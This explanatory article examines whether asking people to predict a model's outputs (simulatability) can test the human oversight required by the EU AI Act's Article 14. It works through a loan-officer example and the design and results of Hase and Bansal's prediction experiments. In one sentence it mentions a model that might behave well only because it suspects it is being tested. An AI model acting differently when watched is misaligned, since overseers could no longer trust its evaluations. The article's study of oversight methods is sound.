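# Testing human oversight of AI by asking people to predict what a model will do

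## What the law asks of human overseers, and what explanations offer them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and intervenes when its output is wrong or harmful. Suppose a bank's loan officer reviews applications after a credit-scoring model has scored them. One applicant earns €2,400 a month, owes €9,000 and has missed two payments in the past year. The officer's screen shows a low score, a recommendation to refuse the loan, and a short list of the factors behind the score. The missed payments count most against the applicant, the debt counts somewhat less, and the income counts slightly in the applicant's favour. The officer can accept the recommendation or overrule it.

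The officer here is the overseer, and the list of factors is an explanation, in the broad sense of anything shown to a person to convey why a model gave an output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops such explanations, often test them by asking people to predict what the model will do with another applicant. Regulators need a way to tell whether an overseer can do the job, and they could use the same test. Whether they should depends first on what the law requires.

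### Article 14 and the five abilities

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that already enforce similar but less specific rules. The EU Act sorts AI by risk and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines would keep a bank's model in that class even when a loan officer is involved, because human involvement does not change what a system is for.

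The duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In the example, the provider is the firm that sells the scoring model and the deployer is the bank.

Article 14 is mostly about design. Paragraph 1, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. This particularly concerns risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data governance and cybersecurity, have been applied. Oversight is therefore a late safeguard meant to prevent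 or reduce harm, so an officer who understands the model very well but lets a wrongful refusal through has not fulfilled its purpose.

Paragraph 4 turns this purpose into five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, which includes detecting and dealing with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The loan officer might need to know, for instance, that the model performs poorly on self-employed applicants.
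- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. A score of 540 means little to an officer who does not know whether it expresses a probability of default or a rank among applicants.
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
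- (e) intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar.

Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. An inspector can press a stop button and see whether the system halts. Understanding, awareness and correct interpretation are states of a person's mind, so an inspector can't check them as directly. The ability to override the system is partly checkable, because the overseer needs a working button and also the judgement to know when to press it.

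Point (b) is also limited, because it requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias, and a person can be aware of a bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act obliges providers to enable this awareness, and describes the division of responsibility between provider and deployer as asymmetric.

Article 14 comes closest to mentioning explanations in point (c), which gives "interpretation tools" as an example of what to take into account. The article itself does not require a provider to show the loan officer a list of factors. A provider could try to meet point (c) with a clear manual and a training course.

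Paragraph 3 lets a provider comply in two ways, which it may combine. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, as with the factor list on the officer's screen. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second officer rechecks every refusal close to the cut-off. Either way, the measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Article 14 sets a required number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

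### What the bank must do

A deployer's central duty under Article 26 is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The bank remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the measures the provider has identified.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If the bank has reason to think that using the model as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act regulates, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A financial institution meets the general monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on it. The bank must also tell loan applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case.

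The split affects what a test of oversight can show. The provider has to make the abilities possible without yet knowing who the overseers will be. The bank picks the officer, sets the workload and decides how much authority the officer has. A test of the display with volunteers would bear mainly on the provider's part. The bank would learn little from it about how a tired officer performs with ninety files to clear by evening. Neither article prescribes a test, or a level of performance at which an overseer counts as competent.

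### When the duties begin

Article 14 does not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with Article 26 and the rest of the core high-risk rules. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

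The new dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|--|--|--|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the bank's model is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Many loan officers may therefore keep working for years with models that Article 14 does not cover. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

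The legislators blamed the delay partly on the late preparation of technical standards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and a way for the EU to gain time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive.

### The missing standard

Standards usually turn a general legal duty into something that an engineer or auditor can check. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the Official Journal. A provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" onto public authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply.

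In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, reports one harmonised standard so far, with the others still in development.

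That one standard is EN 18286, which became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It sets out how providers of AI systems should manage quality. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, not Article 14. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC credits the standard with addressing human oversight, among other measures. But a standard for managing a provider's processes does not establish whether a loan officer can oversee a scoring model.

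A dedicated standard, prEN 18229-3, exists only as a draft. The German standards institute published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents follows Article 14 fairly closely, with clauses on interpreting outputs, on disregarding, overriding and reversing them, and on bringing the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover overload and the time an overseer has to react. On automation bias, the draft has one clause on awareness and another on testing, which suggests that the drafters want more than the awareness in point (b). No heading mentions predicting the model's outputs.

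In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14, and an international guidance document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, has reached the draft stage. Neither carries the presumption of conformity. If the harmonised standard includes a method of testing, that method will carry far more legal weight than its inventors probably intended.

### What an explanation looks like

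Explanations take several forms, and experiments on prediction have used most of them. The list on the loan officer's screen resembles the output of LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights show which features raised or lowered this applicant's score, but they may be quite wrong for a very different applicant.

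Anchors gives a rule instead of weights, such as "if the applicant has missed two or more payments and owes more than €8,000, the model refuses". The method searches for conditions under which the output stays the same with high probability, for example in 95 per cent of cases, when the other features vary. The officer learns from the rule which applicants it covers, but not how the model treats anyone else.

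Prototypes explain by resemblance. The officer sees a few representative past applicants whom the model refused, and how closely the present one matches them.

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the input, usually an image, with the strongest colours on the parts that most influenced the output. A radiologist, for example, might see a red patch over part of a chest X-ray. Saliency maps are of little use for a credit file.

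A counterfactual example shows a similar input that would have led to a different output. The officer might read that the model would have approved the applicant if they had missed one payment instead of two.

Language models can also write a rationale, a few sentences of ordinary prose that give reasons for an answer. This is the easiest form of explanation to read, but the same model writes it, and there is no guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

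All of these rest on the hope that an officer who can see why the model refused someone will be more likely to notice when the refusal was wrong. That hope is reasonable, but a fluent explanation might just as easily lead the officer to stop checking. Because the hope concerns people as much as software, it can only be confirmed by observing people.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between two extremes, a checklist and an experiment. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that someone has told the officer about automation bias, that the officer has taken a course on the model's limits, and that there is a stop button. The auditor can finish in an afternoon, and every item may be ticked even though the officer still lets bad refusals through. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while experimenters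 record whether the overseers detect erroneous outputs, step in when they need to and override the right decisions.

The experiment is closer to the purpose in paragraph 2, but it is expensive. It requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and no one has settled how often to repeat it after the model or the staff change. Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Scoring is also difficult in lending, because a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Yet Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

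The law names five abilities but does not say how to show that an overseer has them. A prediction test might help, because it produces a number, which a checklist does not. The experimenter needs only the model, some inputs and some people, and can score their answers against what the model did. The experimenter does not need to know what the model should have done, but this is also a reason to doubt the test, because paragraph 2 is about harm to applicants, and harm depends on what the model should have done.

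## What it means to be able to predict a model

A prediction test measures what researchers call simulatability, the degree to which a person can predict a model's outputs. The term also has a stricter meaning, which a loan officer could fail to meet even if she predicted a model's outputs well.

### Running the model by hand

The stricter meaning goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which examines what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Lipton treats simulatability as transparency of the whole model, meaning that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation that produces the output.

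Suppose the bank's model multiplies five features by five weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The officer could do that with a calculator in a couple of minutes. With two thousand features, the same kind of arithmetic would take a working day, longer than the "reasonable" time Lipton allows for a model to count as simulatable. He therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough that estimates of a reasonable time could differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

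A model's size can also mean either the size of the whole model or the number of steps it takes to reach one prediction. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions about each applicant can have 1,024 end points. The officer can follow one applicant down the tree in a minute, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's definition and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them.

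Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, checked whether people can in fact run models by hand. They asked 1,000 people from an online panel to run a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model turns into a probability) and a tiny neural network with three hidden nodes. Participants followed a diagram of the tree and filled in worksheets for the other two. The experimenters then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output, this time without blanks in which to redo the sums. They analysed the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had really tried:

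| Model | Ran the model correctly | Gave the right output after a small change |
|--|--|--|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. People did somewhat better than that when they worked through the neural network's calculations, though some needed more than half an hour. After the small change to an input, their answers were no better than guesses. A person can evidently complete a calculation without learning how changing an input would affect the result.

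### Predicting as a task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a model interpretable if it can be explained in a way people understand, and they propose to evaluate this through tasks that people perform. In the forward task, a person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual task, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. For a rejected loan application, a loan officer might answer "one missed payment fewer".

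Doshi-Velez and Kim never use the word "simulatability". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, applied it to the two tasks and changed the second. They showed participants an edited input and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to run on a large scale than asking them to invent the edit. This is the usual form of the counterfactual prediction test. For example, the officer sees a refused applicant, learns that the number of missed payments has dropped from two to one, and says whether the model would now approve.

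In this second sense, the person doesn't need access to the model's parameters. A neural network with a billion parameters could be highly simulatable if it refused everyone with a missed payment and approved everyone else, although Lipton's definition would exclude it.

If *m*(*x*) is the model's output on input *x* and *h*(*x*) is the person's prediction, simulatability in the task-based sense is the probability that *h*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) when the tester draws *x* from a chosen set of inputs. An officer who predicts 80 of 100 decisions correctly scores 0.8. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), *h* is a mental model that the person forms from one input, the model's output on it and the model's explanation. The value of *h* can be "cannot tell" when these give no basis for a prediction.

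The score therefore depends on the person, what they have seen and the choice of inputs, as well as on the model. If the model approves 80 of those 100 applicants, an officer who answers "approve" every time also scores 0.8. Some researchers define simulatability as the degree to which explanations help someone predict the outputs, as in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). That is better called simulatability gain, the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. An officer whose accuracy rises from 40 to 55 per cent shows a large gain but still predicts badly.

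### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers decide on loan files with the model's help, and the experimenter counts how many errors they identify. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace the experts, which makes studies less expensive and allows more participants. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes some formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it contains, and uses it as a proxy for quality.

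Forward and counterfactual tasks are on the human-grounded list. They would still be human-grounded even if the bank recruited its own loan officers as participants, because an officer's job is to decide on loans, and guessing the model's output is at most part of that job. A test in which a predictor model replaces the person is functionally grounded. The experiments that Langer and colleagues describe for compliance testing, in which overseers work on the system itself, are application-grounded.

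Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a claim match the type of evaluation used to support it. A provider who offered a prediction score as proof of effective oversight would break this rule, because the claim is about the real task and the score comes from a simplified one. They list as an open problem what a simplified task must preserve of the real one.

### Neighbouring properties

Simulatability is different from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drove the output. Suppose the officer's screen gives missed payments as the reason, while the model actually relies on the number of recent credit applications. If people who miss payments also tend to apply for credit often, the officer will predict well from an unfaithful explanation. An explanation can also be faithful but useless for prediction. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues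 note that a full list of a model's parameters would be entirely faithful, but too complex for anyone to use. In their experiments with 1,150 participants, none of the usual faithfulness metrics predicted when explanations would be useful to people in practice.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. A sensible banker might write "The applicant's debts are high for someone on this income", and a loan officer may accept that explanation from a model yet be no better at predicting what the model will do with the next application. Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to placate users may end up with "misleading but plausible" ones. Fluent wording does not guarantee that an explanation is useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) presented the passages that had most influenced a language model's answer either in a stiff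 template or in prose smoothed by another language model. The template with whole sentences raised a predictor model's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the smoothed prose raised it by about two.

A model can be predictable without being accurate. A network that refuses loans to everyone with a missed payment is perfectly predictable, but it turns away many people who would have repaid.

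People can feel they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do. An officer may leave a training course sure of how the model works and then predict only 52 of 100 decisions correctly. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour, and found no evidence that higher-rated explanations helped more in counterfactual tests. A survey of officers' satisfaction therefore can't replace a test of their predictions.

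### From prediction to understanding

None of this matters to a regulator unless prediction is evidence of something the law asks for, and the obvious candidate is understanding. Hase and Bansal make the inference in a sentence: a person who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understands why it produces its outputs. Colin and colleagues spell out more of the reasoning. With the steps in order, the argument runs:

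1. To understand a model is to grasp the rules that lead from its inputs to its outputs.
2. Anyone who has grasped those rules can apply them to unseen inputs, and so predict the outputs.
3. This officer predicts the model's outputs on new applicants well.
4. The officer could not do this without having grasped the rules.
5. So the officer understands the model.

Without premise 4, the conclusion does not follow. Even if everyone who understands a model can predict what it will do, a person may predict it correctly without understanding it. Much of the work of designing prediction tests is ruling out ways to succeed without that understanding.

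Premise 2 alone supports a weaker conclusion, that an officer who cannot predict the model has not understood it. This is the claim in the title of Colin and colleagues' paper, and a regulator might use it to screen out unsuitable overseers. Slack and colleagues similarly treat their own tasks as a minimum that an interpretable model should meet.

Premise 1 has some support in philosophy. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, wants criteria for grasping a model that others can verify, rather than a mere sense of understanding. One criterion he takes from the literature is the ability to draw counterfactual inferences, that is, to say what would happen if something were different. A counterfactual prediction test comes close to measuring this ability. Räz also distinguishes knowing *what* a model does from knowing *why* it does so, which involves the relation between the model and the world.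 He considers the first arguably necessary for full understanding, but not sufficient. For example, an officer may know that the model refuses applicants with two missed payments, but not whether missed payments still predict default well after a wave of factory closures. Article 14 expects overseers to understand a system's limitations, which requires some knowledge of the second kind.

### Memory, expertise and arithmetic

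An officer who has worked beside the model for years might remember five hundred files and their outcomes. The officer would predict the model's decisions on those files perfectly without having grasped any rule. Premise 3 mentions new applicants because memory alone isn't enough to predict their outcomes. But the officer could still match each new applicant to the most similar remembered one, which will work very well where most applicants are alike. It seems fair to credit such an officer with a limited understanding that covers familiar cases. The counterfactual test is more demanding, because an applicant with one fewer missed payment still resembles the same old file, but the model's decision may flip.

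*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, mentions a trivial "explanation" that copies the model's weights, which allows perfect simulation with minimal comprehension. Similarly, a person who had memorised every weight and could calculate fast enough could in principle predict the model perfectly while barely understanding it. This person would satisfy Lipton's definition, but premise 4 would still be false.

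*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the true answer for each input, the model's output, and the cases where the two differ. Prediction tests measure a person's grasp of the model's output. Suppose a second officer knows nothing about the model but knows lending so well that she always has the true answer, and she gives it as her prediction. Her score will equal the model's accuracy, so if the model is right about 90 applicants in 100, she scores 90 per cent.

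Experimenters can deny her this advantage by including as many wrong outputs as right ones, and her score drops to 50 per cent. That is the correct result for a test of what she knows about the model. But at work, where the output is on her screen, she would notice every error, because each one would contradict her own answer. The corrected test gives a score no better than chance to someone who would make an excellent overseer. (The opposite case, an overseer who predicts perfectly and catches no errors, is just as possible.)

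Even with a balanced set of cases, a predictor can score well without any information about how the model behaves. Poché and colleagues gave predictor models only a description of a classification task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour. Half of the outputs they had to predict were wrong, yet on several datasets they predicted more than 70 per cent correctly. Giving the true answer every time would have scored only 50 per cent, so they must have anticipated at least two in five of the model's mistakes, presumably because they were inclined to make the same ones. Similarly, a bank officer who learned the job from the same past decisions used to train the bank's model might predict its errors by sharing them, and would be poorly placed to object to them.

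The third officer has the opposite problem. She knows that missed payments count most, debt comes next and income matters little, and she can say whether each change would raise or lower the score. But she can't work out whether an applicant will score 538 or 541 when the cut-off is 540. She fails Lipton's test, as did the third or so of Slack and colleagues' participants who got the logistic regression wrong with a worksheet in front of them. She passes another criterion that Räz discusses, from de Regt and Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), which requires that a person can anticipate a theory's qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Physicists often meet this standard for equations they would rather not solve by hand.

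Her case counts against premise 2, and so against using prediction tests for screening, because a low score may reflect poor arithmetic. A tester can reduce the problem by asking only for the direction of a change, or by choosing applicants well away from the cut-off, although choosing such applicants also makes the test easier for everyone else.

### Why not just run the model?

A blunter objection is that there is no reason to test people on something the software does perfectly. The loan officer never has to guess the model's output, because it is on the screen. To see what one fewer missed payment would have done, the officer could change the figure and run the model again, if the bank allowed it.

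In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) have AI agents predict how edits to a prompt will change a language model's behaviour. They accept that success on this test is "not useful in itself". In one of their examples, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". An explanation that blames the names correctly predicts this result, but anyone with access to Gemma could have found it by making the edit and running the model.

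Researchers defend prediction as a proxy for cases where explanations matter most because nothing else can check them. For example, developers may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, which no simple edit can settle. Researchers therefore practise on similar questions whose answers they can check, and treat failure there as a bad sign for the harder cases. The proxy is useful only to the extent that the two kinds of question overlap, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the model, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

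Running a loan model shows an officer its decisions only for the applicants they think to test. Ten features with five possible values each make nearly ten million different applicants, and no officer will try them all. An officer who knows that the decision often depends on missed payments will check a file more carefully when the bank's own computer failure caused the missed payment. It helps to know when and why the model's behaviour changes, and predicting its output correctly on altered inputs is a reasonable sign of that knowledge.

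But a proxy is justified when what it stands for can't be measured directly, and in lending it partly can be. Even without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans, the bank can slip files with known faults into an officer's usual pile and count how many the officer catches.

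## How a prediction test is designed and scored

A prediction test can easily measure the wrong thing. In 2020 Hase and Bansal designed a forward test and a counterfactual test to isolate the effect of explanations. Their results are dated because they come from two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right about 81 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively. Later researchers have reused the design, and Hong and Roth still used the counterfactual version for language models in 2026.

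The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one dataset and one kind of explanation: LIME, Anchors, prototypes, a decision boundary explanation (which edits the input step by step until the output flips), or a composite of all four. Ten students came back to do a second pairing of dataset and explanation. After dropping two people who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests to analyse.

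### The two procedures

The forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 examples. Each one shows the input, the true answer and the model's output, but no explanation.
2. The participant puts the examples away and predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have.
3. The participant goes back to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
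4. The participant puts the examples away again and predicts the outputs on the same new inputs as in step 2.

The simulatability gain is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. Suppose a loan officer takes the test with 32 new applicants and correctly predicts 20 of the model's decisions the first time and 24 the second. Her accuracy rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. This is a net figure, so she might have corrected seven wrong predictions and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

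Hase and Bansal score an explanation method by subtracting people's accuracy without explanations from their accuracy with them. Colin and colleagues instead divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts for more than a rise from 80 to 90.

The counterfactual test has no separate learning phase. The participant sees an input, the true answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicts the model's output on the altered version. After 16 or 32 inputs, the participant repeats the same predictions, now with an explanation of the model's output on each original input. For a refused loan applicant, the explanation would list the factors behind the refusal.

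Hase and Bansal generated the altered inputs automatically. For each original input, they made 10,000 randomly edited versions, ran the model on them, and picked one at random from those that produced the output they needed. They changed one to three features in the personal records and replaced a few words in the reviews with words of similar meaning.

### Four ways to get a good score for the wrong reason

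Many explanations include the output that people are asked to predict. One of the LIME explanations in the experiment listed the influence of five words in a film review and gave the total evidence for a positive verdict as 0.41. Anyone who knows that a total below 0.5 means "negative" can give the model's output without reading the review. Colin and colleagues imagine the extreme case, an "explanation" that only encodes the output, which would get a perfect score without teaching anyone anything about the model.

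The forward test keeps explanations from giving away the answer by explaining one set of inputs and testing on another. Hase and Bansal found three studies from 2018 and 2019 that used the same inputs for both. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants still predicted a model's output on a text while looking at the explanation of that output. *ConSim* (2025), which uses a predictor model in place of the person, withholds explanations during testing to avoid this problem. In the counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on the screen because it concerns the original input, and the participant already knows the model's output for that input.

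People also learn from examples alone. An officer who has seen 16 applicants and the model's decisions on them will have noticed something about missed payments, even without a list of factors. If she then predicts 70 per cent of new decisions correctly, the explanations may have contributed all of the 20 points above chance or none of them. Steps 1 and 2 provide the comparison needed to tell. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier evaluation had included a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. Their students averaged 63 per cent on film reviews and 71 per cent on personal records before seeing any explanations.

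A participant who may skip items can score well by answering only a few easy ones. For example, the Anchors rule that the model refuses anyone with two or more missed payments and debts above €8,000 might cover 10 of 40 test applicants. An officer who answers only for those 10 scores 100 per cent. If she has to answer for all 40 and guesses on the other 30, she can expect about 25 correct answers, or 62.5 per cent. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input so that participants who knew only a narrow rule would not appear to understand the model as a whole.

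The last shortcut is to ignore the model and give the true answer. Removing it takes some arithmetic.

### Why half the outputs should be wrong

Suppose the model can only approve or refuse, and that it is right on a share *a* of the test items. Let *r* be the share of its right outputs that a person predicts, and *w* the share of its wrong outputs that the person predicts. The person's score is then

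score = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

For the lending expert who always knows the true answer but knows nothing about the model, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0, so her score equals *a*. She scores 90 per cent on a sample where the model is right nine times in ten, and 50 per cent on a balanced sample.

Balancing works for less expert people too. Someone who knows the true answer 80 per cent of the time, for every kind of applicant, correctly predicts 80 per cent of the model's right outputs and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. They score 74 per cent on the unbalanced sample (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 50 per cent on the balanced one. People with any other level of expertise also score 50 per cent on the balanced sample.

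The calculation assumes that the person is equally good on the items the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. This is often false, because people also tend to misjudge the applicants the model gets wrong. Suppose an officer knows the true answer for 95 per cent of the applicants the model gets right, but only 60 per cent of those it gets wrong. If she always predicts that the model will give her own answer, she scores 67.5 per cent on a balanced sample without knowing anything about the model. Shared mistakes presumably also helped Poché and colleagues' predictor models. Balancing therefore removes most of the advantage of knowing the answer, but not the advantage of making the same mistakes as the model. Comparing scores from before and after people see the explanations helps, because shared mistakes raise both scores.

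Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives in their forward test, so a participant who always answered "positive" would score 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, each altered input had an even chance of keeping the original output, so always answering "no change" would do no better than random guessing.

Researchers who reuse the template sometimes leave this control out. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) followed the four steps of the forward test with 241 people from the researchers' university. The model picked out Amazon reviews of chocolate bars that had nothing to do with the product. The study balanced relevant and irrelevant reviews but not right and wrong outputs, and the model was very accurate. Participants correctly predicted 70 to 76 per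 cent of its outputs before they saw explanations. Afterwards, their accuracy changed by −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points with the three kinds of explanation. The researchers suspect that some people judged the reviews for themselves, despite several reminders to simulate the model. That is a sensible strategy when the model is nearly always right, and it leaves little room for explanations to improve predictions. The 2025 study of text explanations has the same weakness, because it used texts on which its models were 80 to 90 per cent accurate.

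Researchers can also remove the influence of prior knowledge by inventing the task. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would assign a jagged curve to "Class A" or "Class B". The class depended on a small peak or valley hidden among similar ones, and a heatmap marked its location. The measurement is cleaner because participants have no prior opinions about the classes, but it is less like real work, where a loan officer's performance depends on her opinions about applicants.

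Balancing also has a drawback, because the test no longer has the same mix of right and wrong outputs as the job. Suppose an officer predicts 85 per cent of the model's right outputs and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. She scores 57.5 per cent on a balanced test, but at work, where the model is right nine times in ten, she would predict 79.5 per cent of its outputs. Neither figure alone shows that she predicts fewer than a third of the model's mistakes. It would be better to report the two rates, *r* and *w*, separately, so that readers can calculate the score for whatever mix of cases they expect.

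### What Hase and Bansal found

The analysis covers 2,166 responses. The table gives each method's simulatability gain in percentage points. Two columns split the answers by dataset (film reviews and personal records), and two split the same answers by test (forward and counterfactual).

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
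| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. LIME raised accuracy on personal records by 11.25 points (*p* = .014), and prototypes raised it on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (*p* = .032). Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for prototypes. The table also contains twenty comparisons, so on average one would look significant by chance even if explanations had no effect. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for this, which would require *p* to be below .0025.

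The LIME result is the most encouraging for the bank, because a loan file is also a table of features. But the students who were given LIME for personal records gave only 179 responses, which is the work of three or four people.

All five methods show a positive gain on the counterfactual test, with an average of about 6 points when weighted by the number of responses. The same average for the forward test is zero. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. If the same is true of the factor list, it might help an officer think about the applicant in front of her without giving her a general picture of the model.

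The students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and they rated LIME and the composite highest on both datasets. The composite averaged 5.1 on personal records but improved prediction accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also compared ratings with answers on individual counterfactual items. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for records. These ranges are consistent with a modest link between ratings and usefulness, but the link is too uncertain to rely on.

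### Two film reviews

In one item from the counterfactual test, the model had called the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. Participants had to predict what it would call an altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model called this positive too. Before participants saw explanations, three of six responses were correct. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six were.

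According to the LIME explanation, "funny" and "moment" pushed the model towards "positive", and their weights plus the starting value came to 1.04. The only notable negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar "bothers", so a student could reason that the output would stay the same. The prototype explanation supported the same prediction. It showed a similar lukewarm review ("isn't a great movie, but...") and marked "but" and "funny" as the important words, both of which remained after the edit.

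In the failure case, the model had also called the original sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive. The edit changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model switched to negative. After people saw explanations, only seven of 13 responses predicted the switch, and no explanation method raised accuracy above its level before the explanations.

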